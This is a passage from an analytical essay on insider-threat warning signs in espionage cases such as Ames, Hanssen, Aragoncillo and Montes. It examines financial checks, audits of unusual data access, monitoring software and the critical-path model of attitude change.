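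None of this showed that the family had given Ames money, and it conflicted with the colleague's tip. Yet the investigators took it as support for his story, and they suspended the inquiry that autumn because of it, the polygraph result and the background check. They had not examined his finances in Rome or worked out when he had become rich.

### An officer with a real inheritance

The investigator had recently finished a very similar case. In spring 1988 the CIA began investigating another officer in Ames's division, who had access to some of the lost Soviet cases. A colleague had reported that the officer was spending more than a CIA salary could explain. The investigator confirmed that the spending far exceeded the salary, but the officer showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and found no connection with the lost cases.

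| | The cleared officer | Ames |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the lost cases | Some of them | Nearly all of them |
| Colleague's tip about spending | 1988 | November 1989 |
| Explanation | Spouse's inheritance, which was true | Wife's family money, which was false |
| Polygraph record | Difficulty getting through routine tests, with damaging admissions unrelated to security | Passed in 1986 and 1991 |
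| Effect on the officer's work | Removed from sensitive operations | Kept access to sensitive material |

Judging the two officers by lifestyle and polygraph record would have cast suspicion on the wrong one. The officer with the inheritance lost access to sensitive work, while Ames moved in October 1990 to the Counterintelligence Center, where he could read about nearly every American double agent. The earlier case may also have made a rich spouse a more believable explanation for Ames's wealth, though this does not appear in the reviews.

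The CIA let the first officer prove where the money came from but never asked Ames to do so, for fear of warning him. Inheritance documents would normally show who died, how much they left and when the money arrived. Ames could have produced only a letter he had arranged himself.

### Matching the deposits to the meetings

In spring 1992 a joint CIA and FBI team, which already had Ames on a shortlist of suspects, told the investigator to finish the financial inquiry. This time the CIA used the counterintelligence exception in the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally protects bank customers' records from federal agencies. In June the investigator wrote to Ames's known banks and card companies.

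The card companies' replies showed that the couple charged as much as $30,000 in a month. The bank records that followed showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits since 1985, none of it from Ames's salary. Yet in a note to his handlers that June, he complained that he was having to sell investments to pay his bills.

Meanwhile another CIA officer was compiling a chronology of Ames's career, including his meetings with Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986. In August 1992 that officer compared the dates of the meetings with the dates of Ames's bank deposits. Ames had usually made his large cash deposits on the business day after a meeting, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

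Until then, his wealth could have come from his wife's family or from a crime unrelated to spying, such as smuggling drugs or emeralds from Colombia. Neither would explain why he so often deposited cash the day after lunch with a Soviet diplomat. His story could be distinguished from the other officer's true one by the timing of the deposits, but not by the amount of money.

The FBI later calculated that between April 1985 and November 1993 Ames spent at least $1,397,300, while his take-home pay was $336,164. A government salary alone could hardly explain a gap of more than $1 million, but a large inheritance could produce the same gap.

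The match was still circumstantial. FBI staff later agreed that it was enough to open an investigation, but they did not open one until the spring of 1993. They became certain only that September, when a search of Ames's rubbish found a note about a meeting with the Russians.

The records needed for the match already existed in 1987 and 1988, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Only about 40 CIA employees had had access to the full range of lost cases, so investigators could have checked them all for unreported Soviet contacts and sudden wealth. This is partly hindsight, because investigators then still thought the Soviets might have broken into CIA communications or the Moscow embassy. But checking 40 people would have been a small effort given the loss of nearly all the agency's Soviet sources.

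### Hanssen's savings account and debts

Robert Hanssen was a trained accountant, and his colleagues saw no sudden wealth. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) found that he received at least $21,000 from Soviet military intelligence between 1979 and 1981. After his wife caught him reading a message from his handlers, he confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity. Hanssen said he then made several $1,000 donations.

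Between 1985 and 1991 the KGB paid the FBI agent Robert Hanssen at least $500,000 in cash and gave him three diamonds. He hid the cash at home in a gym bag, which sometimes held $100,000. He spent some of it on cars, private school fees and a house extension, which would not look strange for a senior agent with six children. He also bought a Mercedes for a stripper he was involved with for a year, and gave her jewels and an American Express card. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported some unexplained cash in 1990, but nobody else seems to have reported concerns about his money.

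His banking was much less discreet. He deposited large amounts of KGB cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. The FBI reinvestigated him only once in 25 years and never asked him to take a polygraph or fill in a financial disclosure form. He could have left the account off a form, but a search of bank records would probably have exposed both him and Ames. Colleagues watching for luxury had a fair chance of noticing Ames but not him.

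By 1999 Hanssen showed a different warning sign, debt. He was near the top of the FBI pay scale but had credit card debts, car loans, bank loans and school fees, and his finances were the worst they had ever been. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, then told him in 1997 that she was running out of money. He decided that he needed about $100,000 from the Russians to last until retirement. He contacted them again in July 1999, and they paid him $50,000 in August.

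Debt helped bring Hanssen back to spying, as it had helped lead Ames into it. It explains Hanssen's earlier spying less well. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General gave most weight to his personality, including his fascination with espionage and his belief that he would get away with it, though he also wanted the money. An investigator looking for a rich spy in 1999 would have passed over Hanssen, who had taken more than half a million dollars but was struggling to pay his bills.

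### How many spies have money to hide

Ames was exceptionally well paid. The PERSEREC database has payment information for 172 of its 209 offenders, and only 18 are known to have received $100,000 or more. Ames is the only one who began in the 1980s and made over $1 million. The table groups the payments Herbig reports.

| Payment received | Began before 1980 (54 with known payment) | Began in the 1980s (68) | Began in 1990 or later (50) |
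|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 (35%) | 41 (60%) | 34 (68%) |
| Under $10,000 | 10 (19%) | 14 (21%) | 4 (8%) |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 15 (28%) | 8 (12%) | 9 (18%) |
| $100,000 or more | 10 (19%) | 5 (7%) | 3 (6%) |

The 68% in the last column overstates how common unpaid spying is among spies who pass secrets. Across all three periods, 94 offenders received nothing, but the authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could hand anything over. Excluding those 46, 48 of the remaining 126 offenders, or 38%, were unpaid.

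Financial checks could not expose the large group of offenders who were not paid. Of these, 24 acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money. Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave Israel access to about 150 documents between 1979 and 1985, also without payment.

Small or disguised payments are almost as hard to notice. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who collected secrets for China, paid James Fondren between $800 and $1,500 for each of his "opinion papers". Fondren wrote 30 of them between 1997 and 2008, so at those rates he earned at most $45,000. Kuo also treated Gregg Bergersen to restaurant meals and trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there, and gifts like these leave little trace in the recipient's bank account.

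Many people who spy in the hope of being paid never are, so counting only those who received money understates how common the motive is. Of the 67 offenders who began in 1990 or later, 37 (55%) had money among their motives, and for 25 (37%) it was the only motive or the main one. Herbig's summary gives a lower figure, 28%, because it is a percentage of all the motives recorded, and most offenders had several.

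### What debt and sudden wealth add

Of the 209 offenders in the database, 68 (33%) reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. For 16 (8%), an immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered the spying. Unexplained affluence appeared in 44 cases (21%) after the spying began. Because the figures come from open sources, they will miss some debts, and hindsight may have added others.

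Unexplained affluence is more common among spies who had money to spend. Only 78 offenders are known to have received any payment. Even if all 44 visibly affluent offenders were among them, little more than half of the paid spies showed the sign.

The figure for debt needs to be compared with the rate among innocent cleared staff, which Herbig does not give. That rate would have to be based on the same loose test, "trouble with debt", and count every colleague with a costly divorce or overdue card bills. If one in ten innocent employees met that test, debt would be about three times as common among spies, but if one in three did, debt would not help to identify spies. ODNI's reviewers found that financial problems tend to precede security violations, but those violations include far more than espionage, and the finding does not show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

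## Unusual access to data

Unusual access to data is the only standard warning sign that an employer can check mostly from its own records, without asking about anyone's friends, marriage or money. The FBI would have had to ask a bank about Hanssen's savings account, for example, but its own computers already had a record of what he looked up at work.

### Two meanings of "unusual"

Access can be unusual because it goes beyond need to know, the rule that people see only the information their work requires, or because it departs from what that person, or colleagues in the same job, normally do. A computer system may still allow unusual access, because systems often let people open far more than their work requires.

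Suppose an analyst who covers Japan spends a week reading files on Brazil because a colleague is ill. Her reading is unusual, but her job requires it. Suppose also that everyone in the next office reads the file on a famous spy case out of curiosity. None of them needs it for work, but their access looks normal because their colleagues are reading it too.

| | Normal for the person or their peers | Out of the ordinary |
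|---|---|---|
| The job requires it | The Japan analyst reads files on Japan | The Japan analyst covers for the Brazil analyst |
| The job does not require it | A whole office browses a famous case | An employee searches a case system for their own home address |

Software that looks for departures from habit would flag an analyst who opens unfamiliar files while covering for a colleague, but it would miss an office where people routinely browse files they don't need for their work. A supervisor who applied the need-to-know rule would clear the analyst and flag the browsing.

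### Hanssen in the file room

While Hanssen was on a criminal squad in New York, before he joined a Soviet counterintelligence squad there, he spent hours in the office's closed file room reading Soviet espionage files unrelated to his squad's work. The room had no access limits, and nobody monitored who used it. He worked out the identities of some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources from the files, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

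Hanssen moved to the counterintelligence squad in March 1979 and first offered his services to Moscow that November, so he did this reading at least eight months before he began spying. Anyone who noticed it would have seen a real breach of need to know, but by a man who had not yet betrayed anything. The reading also had a fairly innocent explanation. Hanssen had been trying to get into counterintelligence work since his first posting in Indiana, and an ambitious agent might have read the same files to prepare for the job.

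### The break-in and the password software

In 1992 Hanssen ran a headquarters unit that dealt with economic espionage and nuclear proliferation. He broke into the FBI's computer system and opened sensitive Soviet counterintelligence documents on the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors. One came from the chief of the Soviet intelligence section, according to *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the report of a commission led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA. Hanssen then grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, presenting it as a demonstration of the FBI's weak computer security.

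Nobody questioned Hanssen's story. Security specialists do break into computers to test them, but they normally get permission first, and a manager could have asked who had given it. Five years later Earl Pitts, a former FBI agent who had pleaded guilty to spying for Moscow, told his debriefers that he had heard of Hanssen hacking into an FBI computer. The FBI did not follow this up because it already knew about the incident.

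From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office. While he held that post, FBI computer specialists found password-breaking software on his work computer and reported it to the official in charge of security programmes. Hanssen said that he had wanted to install a colour printer, which required a system administrator's password, and that the administrator was rarely available. Even if this was true, it didn't excuse breaking the password. He received no punishment, and nobody recorded the incident in his personnel or security file.

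### Thousands of searches

Hanssen's State Department job took no more than a few hours a day, and nobody supervised him. The FBI had given him a computer connected to its Automated Case Support system (ACS), which held its investigative files. He ran thousands of searches for sensitive information that he had no need to know. According to Route Fifty's *FBI study*, the Webster commission found that he did this using only his ordinary ACS access rights.

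Some of his searches look like plain nosiness. According to Time, he ran more than 20 on Bill and Hillary Clinton, whose politics he disliked. An auditor who found only those searches might have concluded that he was bored and opinionated.

Other searches by Hanssen were much harder to explain. He repeatedly looked up his own name, his home address, and the sites he used for dead drops and signals. An innocent employee might look up their own name once out of curiosity, but would have little reason to keep doing so. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen would have struggled to invent an innocent explanation, and that an audit would have identified him as someone worth investigating.

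That judgement benefits from hindsight, but less than most. Before the arrest, an auditor would have recognised searches for Hanssen's name and address, though the searches for drop sites might have meant nothing to someone who didn't know what those locations were used for.

The searches also did harm. In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across the FBI's hunt for a Russian spy. He was that spy, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. This discovery and his debts led him to resume spying that year.

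Justice Department rules required ACS to have an audit function, but the FBI reviewed an employee's searches only after an allegation. Many staff could not have used the function to check even their own cases. Senser, the head of the FBI's new Security Division, acknowledged in his testimony *Enhancements to the FBI's Internal Security* (2002) that the system had contained audit tools from the start but that few users knew about them or understood how to use them.

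### What the FBI fixed

After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI told agents on its most sensitive cases to check every 90 days who had opened their files. Senser called this an excellent start but inadequate. He installed safeguards meant to catch employees who searched for their own names alongside spying terms such as "dead drop".

In 2003 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General objected that the FBI's checks on use of its Automated Case Support (ACS) system relied on the agents running each case rather than independent reviewers, and could detect misuse only after it happened. It recommended immediate alerts when someone opened a sensitive case without authorization, and a separate audit for employees who used the system to find out whether they were under investigation. The FBI replied that improving ACS made little business sense because a replacement was coming, but it abandoned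 that replacement in January 2005.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found considerable progress. The FBI had improved ACS's security, introduced new monitoring and taken sensible steps against some of the weaknesses Hanssen used. But staff still lacked adequate training in ACS, and some technical vulnerabilities remained.

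The FBI had done much less to protect paper documents. It dropped the idea of tagging and tracking them, and the head of its Security Division argued that employees can memorize the most sensitive information anyway. The inspectors accepted that the problem was difficult, but pointed out that Hanssen had walked out of headquarters with classified documents and that the FBI's plan did nothing to stop someone else from doing the same.

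### Leandro Aragoncillo

Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine who had worked in the Vice President's office, joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in New Jersey in July 2004. By September he was using the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS) to find information about the Philippines, where he was born. He passed documents to current and former Philippine officials.

On 5 November 2004 a colleague walked past Aragoncillo's desk and saw search results on his screen with the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted. She was shocked, because his group worked on terrorism, and she reported it to the security officer the same day. The officer doubted that anyone would look up improper material on a screen that faced the room. He also reasoned that Aragoncillo had probably seen more sensitive material at the White House. The officer walked through the office a couple of times, saw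 nothing odd and wrote a memo for the file. He told the inspectors that he had never considered auditing Aragoncillo's searches.

In March 2005 immigration officials asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was intervening in the case of a former Philippine police officer. The security officer joined the call but did not connect it with the earlier report until June. The FBI finally ran an audit in July, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General describes what it showed:

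- In March 2005 alone, Aragoncillo had made searches outside his duties, including regular searches for his own name.
- Between 21 April and 7 July he had downloaded or printed 106 documents, classified and unclassified, that were unrelated to any of his duties.
- He had reportedly viewed many times that number.

The FBI opened an espionage investigation within a week of the second audit and arrested him that September. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in prison. The log had been available throughout the eight months between his colleague's report and the audit.

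The colleague suspected Aragoncillo partly because she knew that he was Filipino and had just visited relatives in the Philippines. Many loyal employees have such ties. His searches were a much better reason to investigate him because they had no connection with his work, and an audit could have checked that without considering where he was born.

### Ames's questions and his 144 documents

Ames showed the same sign in conversation before it appeared in documents. Colleagues in Rome told the FBI that he was interested in matters outside his area. One remembered him asking a lot of questions and saying he was keeping abreast of things. Others said that towards the end of his posting he often asked about cases unconnected with any job he had held. None of them recorded this at the time, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

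No log exists to check these memories against, but they have some support. The FBI confirmed that while Ames was in Rome, the KGB sent him specific questions about past CIA sources in the Soviet services, and he answered them.

After Ames returned to Washington in 1989, he tried several times to widen his access. He offered to set up a group to review all the CIA's Soviet cases, and he asked to become the agency's deputy chief in Moscow. One supervisor thought his request to work on sensitive Soviet cases again was "brazen", given his record. But officers who want promotion also ask for important work, so DCSA's warning about people who volunteer for extra assignments would cover many of the keenest employees in any office.

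In December 1991 the CIA moved Aldrich Ames to its Counternarcotics Center. The following year he complained to the Russians, "My lack of access frustrates me." On 25 June 1993 the FBI searched his office and found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his official duties. That autumn a change in the CIA's computers gave him access to more material, and he used floppy disks to copy cables and reports on Russian and European affairs that had only a marginal connection with narcotics.

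The FBI was already investigating Ames when it found the documents in his office, so they strengthened an existing suspicion. The documents could have raised suspicion earlier if anyone had checked whether he needed them for his job. The Senate committee recommended that CIA staff report any colleague who tried to obtain classified information without an apparent need for it, and that the agency improve its ability to audit computer use.

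### How monitoring software works

Employers can now do much of this comparison automatically. Monitoring usually has four stages.

1. **Logging.** Computers record who opened, searched for, copied or printed what, and when.
2. **A baseline.** Software uses several weeks or months of logs to work out what is normal for each user, such as the number of files opened in a day, the folders used and the hours worked. It may do the same for groups of people with similar jobs.
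3. **An anomaly score.** The software measures how far new activity departs from the baseline.
4. **Human review.** If the score passes a set threshold, an analyst looks at the activity and tries to find out whether the job explains it.

The simplest anomaly score is the difference between a user's activity and their average, divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). If an analyst opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day when she opens 90 scores (90 − 40) / 10 = 5. Most systems combine many such measures and give more weight to sensitive files. Some use machine learning to predict a user's normal activity, then score how wrong the prediction was.

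The score shows only that something has changed. The analyst may have opened 90 files because she had a deadline, so the reviewer has to ask someone who knows her work.

Fixed rules can work alongside baselines. A rule might alert a reviewer whenever an employee searches a case system for their own name, however often they have done it before. Such a rule could have caught both Aragoncillo and Hanssen, the two FBI cases. Aragoncillo began his improper searches about two months after he joined and then made them daily, so a baseline drawn from his own history might soon have treated them as normal. Comparing him with the other analysts in his group would have been more likely to expose him.

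Software can also watch many more systems than people can, but a system that watches every employee's files is itself a very attractive target for a spy. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) studied the use of AI at nuclear facilities. They expect it to monitor continuously and to find patterns across several systems that a human might miss. They also warn that it would give attackers more to attack, that people could misuse it, and that it raises problems of privacy and fairness.

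### What the accuracy figures measure

The most important measures of such software are its detection rate, the share of spies it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people it flags. Both rates depend heavily on whether the developer counts people, days or single events.

If a company has 5,000 innocent employees and its software wrongly flags 1% of their working days, it produces 50 false alarms a day. Over a year of 250 working days, the average employee would set off two or three. Detection rates also depend on whether days or spies are counted. If a spy steals files on 20 days and the software flags one of them, it has detected 5% of the days but 100% of the spies.

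Data are also scarce, because there are few known spies and their employers rarely release their logs. Baweja and colleagues list this scarcity among the difficulties that set this problem apart. Many researchers therefore use synthetic data, logs that a computer program generates for an imaginary workforce. The best-known collection comes from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 imaginary employees are malicious.

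A high detection rate on data like these shows that the software can find the kinds of theft that the designers planted. Real spies may behave differently, and Hanssen's methods changed over 20 years. The false-alarm rate is probably too low, because real employees change projects, cover for one another and browse out of curiosity in ways that a simulation can only partly reproduce. Spies also make up 7% of the staff in the data, a far larger share than in any real workplace. Synthetic data are useful for comparing programs on the same task, but an employer can't learn from them how many real spies a program would catch or how many innocent people it would flag.

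Results from real workplaces would be better evidence, but employers have reasons to keep them secret. The FBI classified the details of the monitoring it introduced after the Hanssen case, so outsiders cannot measure how well it performs.

### Why a log is better evidence than an impression

People who knew these men often judged them wrongly. Hanssen's colleagues saw a devout, anti-communist father of six. Aragoncillo's trainers rated him excellent, and he had passed a polygraph test. The security officer admitted that Aragoncillo's service in the Marines and the White House might have influenced the decision not to act. An audit log records what someone opened, so a reviewer can compare that with the person's assignments without judging whether they seem loyal.

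Logs also record dates, so the FBI could identify exactly which documents Aragoncillo had downloaded between April and July, whereas witnesses only roughly remembered the questions Ames had asked in Rome.

Investigators can also work backwards from a loss. In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested two of its most valuable sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. An FBI task force tried to list the employees with access to the two cases, but poor document controls made this impossible. It investigated no FBI employee who knew of the cases, and in September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although Hanssen had betrayed both men. In 1991 the CIA managed to draw up such a list for its own losses, but it had 198 names, including Ames's. Reliable records of who had actually opened the files might have shortened it considerably.

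Someone still has to decide what each job requires, and some employers define jobs too broadly to give a useful answer. In 2003, every agent in the counterintelligence division at FBI headquarters could open all of the division's cases, including those their own section didn't work on.

### Spies who take what their job gives them

Employees did much of the worst damage with access that was normal for their jobs. In 1985 Ames ran a counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, and his job was to review the CIA's Soviet cases. On 13 June he wrapped five to seven pounds of secret messages in plastic bags, carried them out of headquarters and gave them to the KGB. Monitoring the files he opened would have shown an officer doing his work. A search at the door might have stopped him, but the CIA no longer searched bags.

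Hanssen also took most of his material from his ordinary work, according to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs. He photocopied documents that crossed his desk, learned secrets over lunch, and walked into meetings uninvited. Montes mostly memorised what she read at work. Unusual access is a more useful sign when the secrets are too large to memorise, as with files copied from AI companies.

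Hanssen chose his jobs partly for the access they gave him. He told investigators that he found a post in the Soviet Analytical Unit "overwhelmingly attractive" because he could see so much there. In a post with such broad access, very little reading looks unusual. By contrast, after Ames moved to narcotics, he had no obvious reason to have Russian material in his office, though it had once been his daily work.

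Monitoring may still limit what such people take. Hanssen told the commission that he probably would not have made his searches if the FBI had been watching its computers, and that such monitoring might have prevented some disclosures. The claim is plausible because he kept checking whether anyone suspected him, although he was a practised liar.

Narrower access would make the sign clearer, but it would hinder everyone else's work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, only months after Hanssen's arrest, senior FBI managers removed some of the access restrictions on ACS because the restrictions were slowing the investigation. The managers made the change with almost no input from the bureau's security staff.

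## Changes in attitude, conduct and personal life

Investigators can check a log to see what an employee downloaded, but they depend on colleagues' impressions to learn when someone became bitter or withdrawn. Colleagues also use the word "attitude" for several things that relate to spying in different ways.

### Four meanings of "attitude"

A lasting trait cannot help anyone work out when an employee began to spy. When the CIA assessed Ames for training as an operations officer in the 1960s, he came across as an intellectual and a loner. That might have been a reason to give him a different job, but it had been true for almost 20 years before he began to spy.

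A change from a person's past behaviour is more informative because it can be dated, but illness, divorce or a new boss can also change how people behave. In the PERSEREC database, Herbig found reports of radically different behaviour for 29 of the 209 offenders (14%). Seven changed only before they began spying, 13 only afterwards, and nine both before and during it. Journalists probably missed other cases, but these figures suggest that most spies showed no such change.

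A grievance against an employer can motivate betrayal. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and told him about its sources in Moscow to prepare him for a posting there. In 1983 he made damaging admissions in a polygraph test, and the agency abruptly dismissed him. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, his bitterness grew over the following year, and late in 1984 he decided to retaliate by betraying CIA operations to the KGB. Because he had already left the agency, he had no colleagues there who might have noticed his growing bitterness.

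Political disagreement is with a government's policy, and a person who feels it may be quite content at work. Ana Montes was outraged by American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but so were most of the students and professors around her at Johns Hopkins University, according to the DoD Office of the Inspector General. Her opinion explains a good deal about why she spied, but it would not have distinguished her from her classmates. Treating dissent as a warning sign would also discourage whistleblowers in government and at AI companies.

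### The critical-path model

Security specialists have tried to combine these signs into a sequence. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), describe four steps that may lead an employee to harm an employer:

1. The employee arrives with predispositions. These include psychiatric or drinking problems, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile interests.
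2. Stressors then put pressure on those weaknesses. They may be personal, professional or financial, and even a welcome event such as a promotion can count if it takes effort to adjust to.
3. The employee starts to behave in ways that worry other people, for example by arguing with colleagues, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel.
4. The organisation responds badly. It may ignore the behaviour, investigate it poorly, or dismiss the employee in a way that makes matters worse.

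Shaw and Sellers argue that risk rises as these factors accumulate, roughly in this order, and that very few employees show all of them. They also argue that a good response from the employer can stop this progression.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, illustrates the second step. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. She died after three years of illness, and he said he did most of his spying during those years.

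Howard's dismissal fits the fourth step, as does the case of a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later the officer hacked the company and blamed security staff for treating him rudely and humiliating him. His explanation was self-serving, but Howard's case suggests that such resentment can be real.

The fourth step is also the hardest to test. It covers both inadequate and excessive responses, so a reviewer who already knows that an employee turned can nearly always find one. The first and third steps overlap. Heavy drinking, for example, counts as a predisposition before the job and as a concerning behaviour during it.

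### What the model rests on

Shaw and Sellers drew the model from studies and case histories of several kinds of harm. They apply it in detail to three people, of whom only Benedict Arnold, who conspired with the British in 1780, worked for a foreign power. Chelsea Manning gave secret documents to WikiLeaks, and Aaron Alexis shot people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013.

In one set of attacks on computer systems, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage. In another study of such attacks, 80% of the offenders had already come to their employer's notice for things like lateness, arguments or security violations. These findings may not apply to recruited employees, because a saboteur often wants revenge on an employer, whereas a spy usually needs to keep the job and so has a reason to behave well.

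The evidence about spies themselves is more limited. Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol, 11 were heavy drinkers and seven had convictions for drunk driving. Nine said they drank more while they were spying, so spying may have contributed to the drinking in some cases. Shaw and Sellers do not explain how the 24 were chosen or give the same figures for the spies' colleagues.

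Shaw and Sellers also cite an unpublished study in which 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they first contacted a foreign government. The figure rose to 92% by the time they handed anything over. But a poor performance review, a quarrel or a stressful office counted as a bad experience, and Shaw and Sellers mention no time limit. If an ordinary employee has a 10% chance of such an experience each year, the chance of at least one in 15 years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, so loyal long-serving staff could match the first figure.

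The model's developers have since begun testing it on people not known to have offended. In a pilot study, they gave points for each factor and compared three groups. Employees with no known problems averaged 14.8, employees who had been referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7. The gap is large, and the comparison is useful because few tests of warning signs include any innocent people. However, the averages do not show how far the groups overlap, and the offenders' scores may be too high because investigators usually learn far more about someone they have caught than about anyone else.

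CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says the model often features in discussions of how to detect insiders. But Shaw and Sellers themselves write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and they offer the model mainly for assessing employees who have already attracted attention. They also suggest that intelligence officers could use the same scores to judge which foreigners are open to recruitment.

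### Ames's drinking and his work

Aldrich Ames's early life seems to fit the model well, though his later record fits it less clearly. His father had also worked for the CIA and had a serious alcohol problem. In 1961 Ames and a friend drunkenly took a delivery bicycle from a liquor shop, and in April 1962, soon after he joined the agency full-time, police in Washington arrested him for intoxication.

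| Posting | Supervisors' view of his work | Drinking and security lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Ankara, 1969–72 | Strong at first, but unsuited to field work by the end | None reported |
| Headquarters, 1972–76 | Mostly strong | Security staff helped him home from a Christmas party in 1973. A year later a security officer found him drunk in a compromising position with a colleague. |
| New York, 1976–81 | The best ratings of his career | He left a briefcase of secret papers on the subway, and later left Top Secret equipment unsecured. |
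| Mexico City, 1981–83 | Increasingly weak | He had a loud argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception. After a traffic accident he was too drunk to answer questions from the police. |
| Headquarters, 1983–85 | Excellent | He brought Rosario Casas to CIA lodgings in New York, which endangered other officers' cover. |

Aldrich Ames's ratings depended largely on the kind of work he was doing. He was good at planning operations and handling existing sources, but poor at finding new ones, which was what the CIA wanted from him in Ankara and Mexico City. His worst lapses with secret material came during his most successful posting.

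Timing is the main difficulty. By early 1985, when Ames was thinking of approaching the KGB, his work had improved after a bad spell in Mexico, so a supervisor looking for signs of decline would have seen a recovery. His ratings may have been generous, because the supervisor who gave them had thought highly of him in New York, but that supervisor did rate him slightly lower than before.

The CIA noticed Ames's drinking. One superior in Mexico City counselled him, and another recommended that headquarters assess him for alcohol abuse. Ames attended one counselling session, where he denied having a problem, and his blood tests were normal. The medical office did not know about the earlier incidents in his security file and did not ask, and nobody told his new supervisors either.

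In the summer of 1984 or 1985, Ames got so drunk at a softball game between the CIA and the FBI that someone had to drive him home. He left behind his badge, some cryptic notes and a wallet containing false identity papers. Some witnesses recalled that senior managers were there or heard about it later, but there is no record that they acted. The apparent lack of response lends some support to Ames's claim that others in the directorate had worse problems with alcohol than he did. If he was right, an investigator who started with the heaviest drinkers would have looked at several loyal officers before reaching him.

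### Hanssen's manner and his breaches

Many of Robert Hanssen's colleagues found him odd. He was a dour loner who seemed to think he was cleverer than other people. One supervisor called him the "strangest person" he had worked with at the FBI, yet Hanssen's evaluations in that unit were very favourable. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, nothing in his daily behaviour suggested espionage.

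His predispositions became clear only after his arrest. His father had emotionally abused him, and he had low self-esteem and a fascination with spying. He had collected a Walther pistol like James Bond's, a Leica camera and a shortwave radio, and had opened a Swiss bank account. None of this came out when he applied to the FBI. Shaw and Sellers report that he also told investigators that two generations of police corruption in his family had "really lowered the bar" for him, which an employer could hardly have learned from watching him at work.

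His handling of secrets was a much more visible problem. In the early 1980s he began telling people in other FBI divisions and other agencies about Soviet sources and investigations they had no need to know about. In 1987 he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. Colleagues concluded that they could not trust him and informally tried to limit what he saw. Someone reported the breach to a supervisor, who took no formal action and kept no record of it.

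In the early 1990s Hanssen told British intelligence about a highly sensitive investigation, although FBI management had expressly decided not to. Around the same time he had a physical altercation with a female support employee. The FBI suspended him for five days over the altercation, but his personnel and security files contained no record of his security breaches.

No one could have used these breaches to tell when he was spying, because he talked carelessly about secrets both in the late 1980s, while he was working for Moscow, and in the early and mid-1990s, when he was not. He may have disclosed some of them to seem important, and many indiscreet people never spy.

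The breaches did show that he was unfit to hold secrets, whether or not he was a spy. If supervisors had recorded each one, the FBI would have had good grounds to restrict his access without having to prove espionage. The FBI moved him out of management in 1994, mostly for other reasons, but the following year it gave him an unsupervised post at the State Department, from which he searched the FBI's case files. That decision is the clearest example in his career of Shaw and Sellers's fourth step.

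### Montes and the report of 1996

Montes had strong political views. When she left the Justice Department for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1985, one official suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. In June 1986, a background investigator asked about her loyalty. She replied, correctly, that the Constitution entitled her to criticise the government. The DIA took legal advice and let her keep her clearance.

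She later said the interview had taught her to be much more careful about expressing her opinions, so asking about her politics had made this sign harder to see. Colleagues still knew roughly what she thought about Nicaragua and Cuba, but apparently none of them considered her views extreme enough to worry about.

The DIA had a better reason for doubt in 1991, when Montes admitted that she had misrepresented parts of her past on her job application. The official who reviewed the case noted that she tended to "twist the truth" to suit her needs. But the false statements were six years old, five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her, and she kept her access to secrets.

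She was excellent at work. Supervisors gave her the hardest problems, and George Tenet, then the deputy director of central intelligence, presented her with one of the highest awards in American intelligence. She rarely left her desk, avoided office parties, and fidgeted at birthday celebrations until she could leave. Some colleagues called her "la otra", Spanish for "the other" or "the outsider". She told investigators that she had given up a normal life, so spying may have caused some of her isolation, but many shy people would have behaved the same way.

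On 24 February 1996 Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. Montes went to the Pentagon the next day to help with the response. In April a colleague told DIA security that he suspected she was involved in a Cuban plan to influence American opinion. He pointed out that she opposed US policy on Cuba and that, the day before the attack, she had arranged for officials to meet members of a Washington research group who had recently visited the island. A representative of the group had then said publicly that the United States shared the blame.

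He had also heard that Montes received a phone call at the Pentagon, became agitated and left at eight in the evening, two hours early. The account was second-hand, and Montes said she had left because she was exhausted. Shaw and Sellers list her early departure among the concerning behaviours in espionage cases, but it was weak evidence.

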